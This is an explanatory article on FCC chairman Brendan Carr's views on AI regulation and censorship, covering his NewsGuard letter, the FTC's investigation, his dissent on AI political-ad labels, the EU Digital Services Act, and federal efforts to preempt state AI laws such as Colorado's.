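# Brendan Carr on AI regulation, free speech and censorship

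## Who Brendan Carr is and what he means by a "censorship cartel"

Brendan Carr is an American lawyer who has chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates broadcasting, telephone and cable, since January 2025. He argues that some rules for artificial intelligence give governments a way to control speech, and that state AI laws put ideological bias into AI models. This argument grew out of his earlier campaign against what he calls a "censorship cartel" of technology firms, advertisers, fact-checkers and Biden administration officials who, he says, acted together to suppress lawful speech.

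Carr worked at a Washington law firm, where his clients included Verizon and AT&T, before he joined the FCC's legal staff in 2012. In 2017 he became the agency's general counsel and then, in August, one of its commissioners, on President Trump's nomination. He also wrote the FCC chapter of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, as FedScoop noted. Trump, then president-elect, picked him as chairman on 17 November 2024 and called him "a warrior for Free Speech".

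### The FCC's powers and the First Amendment

The Communications Act gives the FCC its powers, which are strongest over television and radio stations. These stations need an FCC licence and in return must meet a public interest standard. Even over broadcasters, Section 326 of the Act denies the agency any power to interfere with free speech, as the First Amendment lawyer Robert Corn-Revere (2025) has stressed. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's station licences as a likely First Amendment violation, according to Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026).

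The FCC has far less authority online. The free-speech group FIRE argued in *Commissioner, regulate thyself* that FCC authority generally covers the means of transmitting communications, with a few narrow exceptions for content, none of which applies to the internet. The agency's authority over AI looks weaker still. Harold Feld, a communications lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, wrote "I simply do not see how the FCC can assert jurisdiction over AI", as quoted in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). FedScoop reported that Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, told a senator that the FCC has "very dubious authority" to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law.

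The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. A platform that takes down a post, or a firm that publishes a low opinion of a newspaper, violates nobody's constitutional rights and is exercising its own. The Supreme Court took this view of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). As Sullum (2024) pointed out in *The New FCC Chairman's Agenda Contradicts Conservative Principles*, Justice Elena Kagan's opinion treats government attempts to alter a platform's selection of other people's speech as subject to First Amendment review.

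Private moderation becomes a constitutional problem when the government coerces it. Officials may still criticise speech and try to persuade a company to drop it. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such pressure on an intermediary, if proved, violates the First Amendment. Carr recognised the distinction between government and private action in a 2020 post that FIRE quoted, in which he called the government shutting down speech "a 1A issue" and a private platform doing the same "not 1A".

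### The letter of 13 November 2024

Carr (2024) made his accusation in a letter to the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, four days before Trump picked him as chairman. He wrote that Americans had lived through "an unprecedented surge in censorship" and that the four companies had played significant roles in it. He said they had silenced people on political, religious and scientific questions and had worked, often with "so-called 'media monitors'", to drive dissenting news outlets out of business.

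He then listed the cartel's members as technology and social media companies, advertising and marketing firms, fact-checking organisations and "the Biden-Harris Administration itself". He objected to conduct ranging from blocking individual posts to labelling whole websites "untrustworthy" or "high-risk", pushing them down in rankings and reducing their income. All of this, he wrote, "must be completely dismantled".

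Carr's complaint about a "cartel" was about free speech. He made no antitrust claim, although the word is an antitrust term for competitors who collude. His complaint combined two kinds of conduct that the law treats separately: government pressure on platforms, and private companies' own choices about what to carry, what to recommend and where to advertise. As evidence of government pressure, he could cite a letter to Congress that August from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, one of his own addressees, which said Biden officials had pressed the company to take down some COVID-19 content. That pressure was unconstitutional if it amounted to coercion, but the Supreme Court never settled whether it did, because it ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Sullum, a libertarian writer, objected that Carr had also presented the companies' own choices as violations of the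 First Amendment, which they cannot be.

Most of the letter concerned NewsGuard, a firm founded in 2018 that employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. It sells the scores to readers through a browser extension and to companies, including advertisers who want to keep their brands off unreliable pages. Carr called NewsGuard "Orwellian" and part of the cartel. He alleged that it had rated Chinese state propaganda as more credible than some American publications, penalised sites that reported the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and applied its criteria unevenly. He added that one of its advisers had signed the October 2020 letter in which former intelligence officials cast the Hunter Biden laptop story as Russian disinformation. His sources were mostly Republican congressional reports, the conservative Media Research Center and Newsmax, a conservative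 broadcaster that NewsGuard scores at 20.

Carr's leverage was Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. He reminded the companies that this "prized liability shield" is part of the Communications Act, which the FCC administers, and that it protects them only when they act "in good faith". He questioned whether relying on NewsGuard's products would count as good faith, given its record. A company that kept using the ratings might lose its shield and face lawsuits. On a radio show nine days later, he said that companies still relying on NewsGuard were putting their Section 230 position "pretty seriously at risk" and added, "There's a lot the FCC can do", Broadband Breakfast reported.

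Carr's legal reasoning is weak. Section 230 contains two main protections. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, and it has no good-faith condition. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service's decisions, made "in good faith", to restrict material it considers objectionable. Carr applied the good-faith condition to the whole law. It is also hard to see how (c)(2) would cover a browser that displays a third party's rating and removes nothing.

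The FCC also could not easily get courts to accept his reading of Section 230. Carr cited a 2020 opinion by the agency's general counsel that it may interpret the law. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Sullum observed that Carr had praised that ruling. Even a legally unsound threat can work, though, because a company with billions of dollars depending on Section 230 and other business before the government can easily give up a contract with a small ratings firm.

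Carr ended by asking each company for a list of its products that use NewsGuard, a list of those that let customers use it, details of any fact-checker or media monitor its advertising services use, and the names of its outside advertising agencies. He asked for answers by 10 December and cited no power to compel them.

Carr also noted in passing that NewsGuard "offers products for AI systems". None of the four requests mentions AI, but the first two cover every product or service, which would include an AI assistant that used NewsGuard's data. The remark is an early link between the campaign and AI. If a low rating can push a website down a search page, it could also affect which sources a chatbot uses in its answers.

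### NewsGuard's reply

Within days, NewsGuard said, "Every statement in the letter about NewsGuard is false", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fact-Checking Group Rebuts FCC's Carr Over 'False Reports'* (2024). Three days later, its co-chief executive, Crovitz (2024), narrowed this to the letter's "key claims" in *NewsGuard Statement*. He wrote that NewsGuard rates no Chinese state outlet as credible and had never lowered a site's score for publishing the lab-leak theory. He added that advertising agencies use the ratings to send more money to news sites, many of them conservative. Carr's point about the laptop concerned an adviser's signature, but Crovitz replied that NewsGuard itself had never called the laptop a Russian operation.

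The two sides also disagree about what the scores show. The New York Sun reported that left-wing outlets tend to score higher, citing 80 for CNN and 100 for the Washington Post, compared with 69.5 for Fox News and 57 for the Daily Wire. Crovitz countered that Fox News outscored MSNBC and the Washington Examiner outscored the New York Times. These hand-picked comparisons are weak evidence for either side. A gap between left and right could come from biased raters or from real differences in how outlets correct errors and disclose ownership, and finding out would require re-scoring the sites blind. Carr called the reply "a jumble of disinformation, deception and sleight of hand", as quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC commissioner accuses media ratings provider of censorship* (2024).

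The more serious objection to the letter is that NewsGuard would have a right to its opinions even if it were biased. FIRE argued that Carr was the only party threatening First Amendment rights in the affair, as an official who had singled out a private publisher's views as disfavoured and warned other companies off using them. It compared the letter with a post from the same autumn, in which Carr wrote that the First Amendment "prohibits government officials from coercing private parties into suppressing protected speech". FIRE later became NewsGuard's counsel, so it is not a neutral party, but the comparison with *Vullo* is close. In both cases, a regulator threatened companies that wanted something from the government, and the real target was a third party's speech. The main difference is that the New York official had direct power over the insurers, while Carr's power over the four companies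 was doubtful.

The companies had fewer ties to NewsGuard than the letter's tone implied. Google said that it does not use NewsGuard, according to The Washington Times (2024), and Facebook later said the same. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Microsoft offered the ratings free in its browser and that Apple offered the app to Safari users who paid for a subscription.

### The Federal Trade Commission takes it up

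Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, took the federal action that followed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in breach of the antitrust laws. On 20 May 2025 the FTC served NewsGuard with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for records of its ratings, methods, customers and communications back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. That September the FTC approved a merger of the advertising giants Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

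NewsGuard called this retaliation for its journalism, asked the FTC to withdraw the demand, and sued in February 2026. Ferguson rejected the request in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the demand was one of seventeen still outstanding in a broad investigation of advertising boycotts, that it had not changed what NewsGuard published, and that courts might not recognise a claim of retaliatory investigation. NewsGuard had also cited Carr's statements, which Ferguson dismissed as "a red herring", saying Carr had no part in the FTC's decisions. Nothing public contradicts him, and the safer reading is that the two officials shared a view of NewsGuard but acted separately.

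In April 2026 the FTC dropped the demand, telling the court it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement stops them from steering clients' money according to views about a news outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks for it. NewsGuard replied that this made its position worse, which is easy to believe commercially, since agencies are a main route by which its ratings reach advertisers. Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused a preliminary injunction. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge refused because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, which leaves the question of retaliation open. NewsGuard appealed, and at the hearing on 6 October 2026 the judges also pressed its lawyer on harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard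 Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No report of a decision had appeared by early December.

Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog targeted in the same investigation, has done better. In August 2025 a judge granted it an injunction, finding that the FTC's demand to it probably violated the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reported that in October 2025 the appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed. The majority relied on the "unique" facts of the case, so the ruling does not decide NewsGuard's case, but it shows that courts will consider the kind of claim Ferguson doubted.

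### Carr's position on Section 230 since then

As chairman, Carr at first kept up the pressure on social media companies. In February 2025 he told a Washington audience that they were abusing their power over speech and that it was appropriate for the FCC to "take another look at Section 230", Reason (2025) reported. The press reported that month that the agency was preparing an advisory opinion on the law. In a post read out on a FIRE podcast, Gomez objected that such an opinion was "meant to bully private social media companies".

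By September, Carr had softened his position. At a Politico summit on 16 September 2025, he described his stance on Section 230 as "trust and verify", according to Casper (2025), in *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. He still complained that courts had read Section 230(c)(2) as "giving broad immunity to all sorts of content moderation and censorship", but he had softened because Meta and X had cut back their moderation, which he was "happy to see". Newsmax (2025) quoted him giving the same reason. Asked whether the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk a week earlier called for stricter rules on social media, he declined to endorse them and spoke instead of empowering users, according to The Hill's *FCC chief pushes back on social media crackdown talk*.

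A critic would say this confirms the objection to the 2024 letter, because the threat to the companies' legal protection receded once they moderated in a way the regulator liked. Carr could answer that he had wanted less suppression of speech all along and had no reason to press companies that were already suppressing less. He conceded at the summit that he had little leverage over them outside Section 230, saying, "The FCC regulatory authority declines when you get to social media."

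## What Carr has said about AI and speech

Carr complained about political bias in AI almost nine months before he wrote to the technology companies about a censorship cartel. He has since claimed, on separate occasions, that AI developers build their own politics into their models, that a rule requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI would let federal officials police political speech, and that European moderation law could push American companies to censor people in the United States.

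In their strongest form, Carr's claims can be combined into one argument. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event usually gets a single answer and cannot see which training choices or hidden instructions shaped it, so a slant in the model reaches everyone who asks. A government that can tell developers or platforms what counts as misleading can reach just as many people without openly banning anything. Carr has not combined the claims this way himself, and they need different evidence, because a developer's choices about its own model are private conduct, while disclosure rules and moderation laws are acts of government.

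### Google Gemini and the call for "guardrails"

In February 2024 Google paused the image generator in Gemini, its AI chatbot, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures and refused to show White people. Carr, then the senior Republican commissioner at the FCC, discussed the episode on television late that month and said that "the political ideology that permeates Silicon Valley is finding its way into algorithms", according to Fox Business' *FCC commissioner makes admission over political bias, ideology that 'permeates Silicon Valley'*. He said the engineers who train a model and choose its data "have envisioned the perspective and the bias that they wanted". As evidence, he said that Gemini made the same kind of change whatever the user asked for.

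Google conceded part of this. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director for Gemini, said that it was generally good for the generator to show a wide range of people, but that "it's missing the mark here". Google had wanted variety, but nothing in his statement suggests that it wanted false history. A consistent error is good evidence that some design choice affects every query, but it cannot show whether Google had a political motive or was clumsily trying to serve users around the world.

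Fox Business also described informal tests of four chatbots. Meta's produced no pictures of White people, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did. Gemini and Meta's chatbot would not discuss the achievements of any one race, while the other two would. These results support Carr's point that a company's choices change what its users see. They fit less well with the idea that Silicon Valley has a single ideology, since a user who disliked Gemini's answers could get different ones from a competitor.

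Carr called for government action on the content of AI models, saying that "we have to step in" at the federal or state level and put "guardrails" in place to promote a diversity of views. He wanted the guardrails to promote "speech, not censorship", but he did not say what they would require or who would judge whether a model's answers were diverse enough. Those details matter because a rule that made a developer present more viewpoints would change the content of its model's answers. That July, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar aim for social media, holding that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of a better balance. Requiring developers to publish the instructions they give their models would be easier to defend, but it would still compel disclosure, and Carr was about to attack a disclosure rule at the FCC.

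### The dissent on AI in political advertisements

In July 2024 the FCC's Democratic majority voted 3 to 2 to seek comment on a rule about AI in political advertising. Stations would have to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have to announce that the ad "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence" and put a notice in their online political files, according to Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Moves Forward*. The proposal also covered cable and satellite services, but did not ban or restrict AI content.

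Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who then chaired the FCC, argued that voters had a right to know when a campaign had used AI. She pointed to an AI-generated robocall that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and to altered images of Donald Trump that Ron DeSantis's campaign had circulated. Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024) reported that she denied the rule would involve "telling the public what is true and what is false". Viewers would learn how an advertisement was made and could judge it for themselves.

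Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called the plan "as misguided as it is unlawful". He first argued that Congress gave the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, exclusive authority over the Federal Election Campaign Act, including its disclosure rules for television and radio advertisements. He cited a 1988 appeals court decision that the Postal Service could not add its own disclaimer requirements to mail soliciting political contributions. The FCC's role in candidate advertising, he argued, is limited to ensuring that stations give candidates equal access, keep a public record of their advertisements and disclose who sponsored them. In his view, Congress denied the agency any wider power by assigning it these narrow tasks.

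Rosenworcel replied that the FEC's authority covers only federal candidates, not independent issue campaigns or state and local elections. That is a fair answer to the claim of exclusivity, because the FEC cannot have exclusive power over advertisements it cannot regulate. But the FCC still needed a statute of its own. Section 315 of the Communications Act, the main provision on candidate advertising, imposes programming duties only for candidate advertisements, not for issue advertisements. FIRE (2024), which would later criticise Carr's letter about NewsGuard, noted that the FCC conceded this in its proposal. The FCC's legal authority was therefore weakest for issue advertisements, which were part of the gap Rosenworcel wanted to fill.

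Section 315 forbids stations to censor candidates' advertisements, and Carr also asked how the FCC could penalise a station for running an unlabelled advertisement that the law obliged it to run. A station could add the label itself, but FIRE argued that attaching a warning to a candidate's message would be interference that Section 315 prohibits.

Carr's objection to the definition is also persuasive. The proposal covered any image, audio or video made with "computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicts a person, an event or a situation. Carr said that this could include computer graphics, a cropped photograph or a tool that improves the sound of someone's voice. Lawyers would tell campaigns to label everything to be safe, and viewers would then learn nothing from the label. He did not quote the end of the definition, which mentions AI-generated voices and actors that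 seem human. Those examples show what worried the FCC, but they do not narrow the rule, because they follow the words "including, in particular".

The rule would also have applied unevenly. The same advertisement would have carried a label on broadcast television but not on a streaming service or social media site, where the FCC had no authority to require one. Carr thought viewers might take a missing label online as a sign that the content was real. His fellow Republican commissioner Nathan Simington added that campaigns might move their spending online to avoid the label, Communications Daily reported. Uneven coverage counts against an FCC rule, which could cover only part of the market, but not against disclosure in general, since Congress could pass one rule for every medium.

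The part of Carr's dissent closest to his later campaign was about complaints. The FCC had asked whether stations should have to act when a "credible third party" told them that an advertisement contained AI-generated content. Carr asked who that would be, and said he hoped it would not be NewsGuard or the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group. He expected partisans to file floods of complaints "as a cudgel to chill opponents' speech". The risk was real, because a station with little time to check a complaint would have good reason to side with the complainant. But the FCC had only asked for comment on the idea, and could have dropped it and kept the rest of the rule.

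Carr's most serious charge was that the FCC's theory had "no limiting principle". The agency had relied partly on a 1960 policy statement under which broadcasters were expected to remove false, misleading or deceptive material or risk losing their licences. Carr said such authority would let the FCC act as "the nation's speech police". If the agency could regulate broadcasts whenever it thought they might mislead people, he asked, "Why stop at AI? Why stop at political ads? Why stop at disclosures?" Rosenworcel could answer that labelling how an advertisement was made is very different from ruling on whether it is true, but her reliance on a policy about falsehood made that answer harder to accept.

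Other parts of the dissent were weaker. Carr recalled that the New York Times had criticised videos of Biden's frailty as misleading "cheap fakes" and, in his telling, later treated one of them as evidence of the president's decline. He admitted the example did not involve AI. It shows that people can misjudge truthfulness, but the proposed label would not have required anyone to judge it. Carr also presented the rule as part of a Democratic National Committee effort to change the rules before the election, because the committee had supported a similar petition to the FEC from the consumer group Public Citizen. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, replied that state laws on AI in political advertising had all come from bipartisan efforts.

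Although Carr wrote at length about political speech, he made hardly any First Amendment argument in the dissent. FIRE made one in a comment that September, which cited him with approval. It argued that the rule would compel speech and apply only to political messages, so courts should review it under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. FIRE thought the rule would also fail an easier test, because the FCC had offered little evidence of harm from broadcast advertisements and none that a label would help. An advertisement that used AI to translate a candidate's speech would carry the same warning as one that faked an opponent's voice. FIRE also argued that any duty to disclose should fall on advertisers, who know how they made their material, not on stations.

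The FCC adopted no rule before the election, and Carr, the proposal's leading opponent on the commission, became chairman in January 2025. It is unclear whether the agency formally withdrew the proposal. Carr had pointed to the FEC as the proper place to consider the issue, and he may well have been right about which agency had the authority. But the FEC rejected Public Citizen's petition, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, and made no rule either. Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic FEC commissioner, said that her agency could have issued a rule in time if it had moved faster.

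### The Digital Services Act and the Barcelona keynote

On 26 February 2025, as chairman, Carr (2025) wrote to the heads of ten organisations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, X and the Wikimedia Foundation, about the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires large online platforms to deal with illegal content and reduce risks such as election manipulation. Carr wrote that it forces companies to "censor, monitor, and report on users' speech" and gives priority to complaints from government-approved "trusted flaggers". Companies that refuse to comply can be fined up to six per cent of their annual revenue.

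Carr worried that European rules could reach Americans in two ways. A company might apply the stricter European moderation policy everywhere because it found a single policy cheaper to run, or European authorities might order it to remove material worldwide. Companies could try geofencing (showing different content in different countries), but Carr doubted that this was technically or economically feasible. He asked each organisation to brief him on how it would reconcile the DSA with American free speech.

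The first of these is plausible, since global companies often prefer a single set of rules. But Carr gave no example of the DSA causing a platform to remove an American's post in the United States. For worldwide removal orders, he cited a 2019 European case about a national court's power over a Facebook post, which came three years before the DSA. He also said that platforms must censor blasphemy and insults. Some European countries do restrict such speech, but through national laws. The DSA requires platforms to act on content that those laws already make illegal.

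The dispute has since become partisan in Congress. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), accused the European Commission of using the DSA to impose "global online censorship requirements" on political speech, humour and satire. *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the House Judiciary Democrats' answer to the committee's previous report, compared the law's removal duties with American rules on copyright and child sexual abuse material. The procedures are comparable, but the DSA's also cover some hateful speech that European countries outlaw and the First Amendment protects.

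Carr brought AI into the argument on 3 March 2025, in a keynote at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual meeting in Barcelona. His letter had not discussed AI models. In the keynote, he called the "censorship that is potentially coming down the pipe" from the DSA incompatible with America's free speech tradition, and said the administration was encouraging technology companies to stop the censorship of recent years.

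No official transcript of the speech appears to be public. The fullest account of Carr's remarks on AI comes from MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group that shares his view of the technology companies. The group reported that Carr twice stressed keeping AI free of ideological bias and wanted AI's development to mark "a return to America's commitment to free speech". Vice President JD Vance had used the phrase "free from ideological bias" at an AI summit in Paris three weeks earlier.

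The one full sentence on AI that the group quoted is more ambiguous. Carr had just promised to defend American businesses and insist on "a level and fair playing field" when he said of AI that "we need to apply all those same traditional principles". In that context, he could have meant fair trade as much as free speech. The trade publication Mobile World Live (2025), reporting from the event, also linked his comment on AI to the level playing field. Carr probably connected unbiased AI with free speech, since the group quoted some of his words to that effect, but the accounts do not explain how he thought European law would bias a model.

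European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the censorship allegations "completely unfounded" and said that the aim of laws like the DSA was "the protection of fundamental rights", according to Reuters' *US FCC chair says EU Digital Services Act is threat* (2025). CADE's *Brussels rebukes US over claims of EU censorship* reported that Regnier, answering similar American criticism on another occasion, said the DSA had helped EU users overturn millions of unjustified removals by platforms such as Meta and TikTok. This is a strong argument against calling the DSA simply a censorship law, because it gives people a remedy against the private moderation that Carr had condemned, but it does not address his worry about speech that European governments want platforms to remove.

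### Light regulation and political robocalls in 2026

When Carr returned to Mobile World Congress in 2026, he urged regulators to take a "humble" approach to AI. He warned that overly prescriptive rules could slow the technology down, and offered the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as a model, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *What Mobile World Congress Barcelona 2026 signals for future connectivity* (2026). In this account, he argued on the basis of innovation, not free speech. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reported that he had made a similar case against state AI rules that January, complaining about their cost to startups. A regulator who took this approach would have trouble writing the guardrails he had wanted for Gemini, since someone would have to decide which views a model had left out.

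Later that year the FCC received a request that dealt more directly with AI and political speech. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars most "artificial or prerecorded voice" calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden call, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under this law. Carr supported the ruling, which was unanimous according to Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*.

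On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or recorded voices, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people they call. The FCC invited comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October in its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The change could cover live conversations with an AI system as well as recorded messages. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned that such a system might make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information.

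The Club for Growth argued that the current rules dampen freedom of speech and that AI voices would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Commissioner Anna Gomez opposed the request and predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Carr does not seem to have taken a public position, and the FCC did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the petition. The invitation to comment is poor evidence of his view, because one of the agency's bureaus issued it without endorsing any position.

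His other statements do not make his view clear. In April, Carr called illegal robocalls the FCC's "top consumer protection priority" (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026), but the Club for Growth was asking the agency to make these calls legal. In his 2024 dissent, he objected to changing the rules for political speech shortly before an election. He could argue that this request would remove a restriction, whereas the disclosure rule would have added one, although a late change can disrupt a campaign in either case. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the request as pending on 20 October. The midterm elections passed two weeks later, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

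## The claim that state AI laws put ideology into AI models

In December 2025 Carr extended his complaint about biased AI from developers' choices to state laws. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs several federal agencies to challenge or override state AI laws. Carr praised the order the next day, according to Cole's *FCC's Carr Cheers Trump Order Curtailing State AI Laws* (2025). He said excessive state regulations would "not only hold America back but insert ideological bias into AI models", as quoted in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*.

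Carr's wording closely follows Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump wrote that state laws are "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". He also called for a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Carr listed the same four aims in the same sequence, changing "censorship" to "online censorship". In his statement, he endorsed the administration's argument but added no evidence for it and named no state law that had biased a model.

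Trump's two other complaints about state laws don't depend on ideology. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. His only example of the alleged ideological bias was Colorado's 2024 AI Act.

### What Colorado's law required

Colorado passed the Act to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Differential impact means that a rule applied equally to everyone produces worse results for one group, which can be illegal even if unintended.

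The Act's main duties covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about a person's education, job, loan, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination and tell their business customers about a system's risks and limits. A company that used such a system had to assess its effects every year, notify the people it was making decisions about, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

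Trump wrote that the ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", but did not explain how. The argument probably rests on differential impact. For example, a bank's model might correctly predict that 10 per cent of applicants from one group and 15 per cent from another will default on a loan. If the bank refuses everyone above a fixed level of risk, it will probably refuse a larger share of the second group. A developer who feared liability for that gap could lower the second group's risk scores until the refusal rates matched. The scores would then understate that group's real risk, and the law would have made the model less accurate.

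This could happen, but the Act did not require it. The Act covered only "unlawful" impact, and Trump left out the word "unlawful" when he quoted the definition. Discrimination law generally lets a business defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it serves a real business need and that no less discriminatory method would meet that need. The Act also targeted differential treatment, which would include lowering scores for one racial group. A cautious developer would have had better options, such as dropping a variable that added little to the prediction.

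The argument also depends on a model's original output being true, and often it isn't. A hospital model that uses past spending as a stand-in for medical need will underestimate the needs of patients who had trouble getting care. Correcting that error would both reduce discrimination and make the model more accurate. Whether reducing discrimination conflicts with accuracy depends on the data and on what the model is meant to predict, so no single answer holds for all AI systems.

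The Act's defenders say that it governed decisions about jobs, loans and care, not opinions. The text mostly supports them. A chatbot answering a question about history or immigration was not a high-risk system. Google's Gemini image generator, Carr's example of political bias in 2024, would also have fallen outside the duties for high-risk systems, and no such law applied to Google when it made its choices.

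Parts of the Act lend the critics some support. It did not treat a system as discriminatory if a company used it solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination". That exemption reflects a contested view of equality, although it permitted such programmes without requiring them. A developer selling one general model to both employers and the public might also have adjusted it for everyone to reduce its legal risk in hiring. There is no evidence that any developer did so, and the Act never took effect because Colorado postponed its start to 30 June 2026 and replaced it before then.

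### The lawsuits and the replacement law

Trump's order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026). Under the order, the task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

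Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 Act. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on their suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The challengers got much of what they wanted, but no judge decided whether the 2024 Act would have forced a model to produce anything false.

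The interstate commerce argument faces a difficult precedent, since a state law is not unconstitutional just because it affects business elsewhere. Harold Feld, in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, pointed out that the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals even when farmers raised them in other states.

A First Amendment challenge would depend on the kind of output the law regulated. If Colorado had told a developer how its chatbot must discuss race, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice* would have been a serious obstacle for the state. A score that a bank uses to refuse a loan is harder to defend as protected expression. Governments have long banned discrimination in lending and hiring, even though lenders and employers discriminate partly through words and numbers.

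### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

Trump assigned the FTC to develop the argument about false outputs. His order asked the agency to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC missed its 11 March 2026 deadline and published a proposed statement on 1 July, after a 2-0 vote.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the steps of the theory. AI companies lead customers to expect that a model will try to answer accurately and do what they ask, so a company that secretly steers the model towards an ideological goal deceives them. Obeying a state law does not excuse the deception, so federal law overrides a state law that requires such steering. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception, but a company may not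 mislead people about how often they happen.

The FTC applied this theory to Colorado's replacement law as well as the original. It objected that the new law might still make AI companies liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. The FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The word "appears" matters because the theory applies only if a law makes developers deceive people. Liability for discrimination only gives developers a reason to change something, and they might respond by testing the model, warning customers or refusing to sell it for hiring.

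The FTC also weakened its own case for preemption when it accepted, in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that a company may be able to avoid deception through honest disclosures prominent enough to change what users expect. If a developer can adjust a model to comply with Colorado law and clearly tell users that it has done so, it can obey both governments. Arnold & Porter suggested that the FTC could fall back on arguing that state laws obstruct the purpose of federal law by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is weaker than a claim of direct conflict, because the FTC would have to prove that such changes happen and that disclosure fails.

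Critics attacked both the FTC's premise and its claim of authority. A group of state attorneys general (2026) said they shared the FTC's concern about accuracy but rejected its assumption that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objected to the idea that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. EPIC (2026) argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

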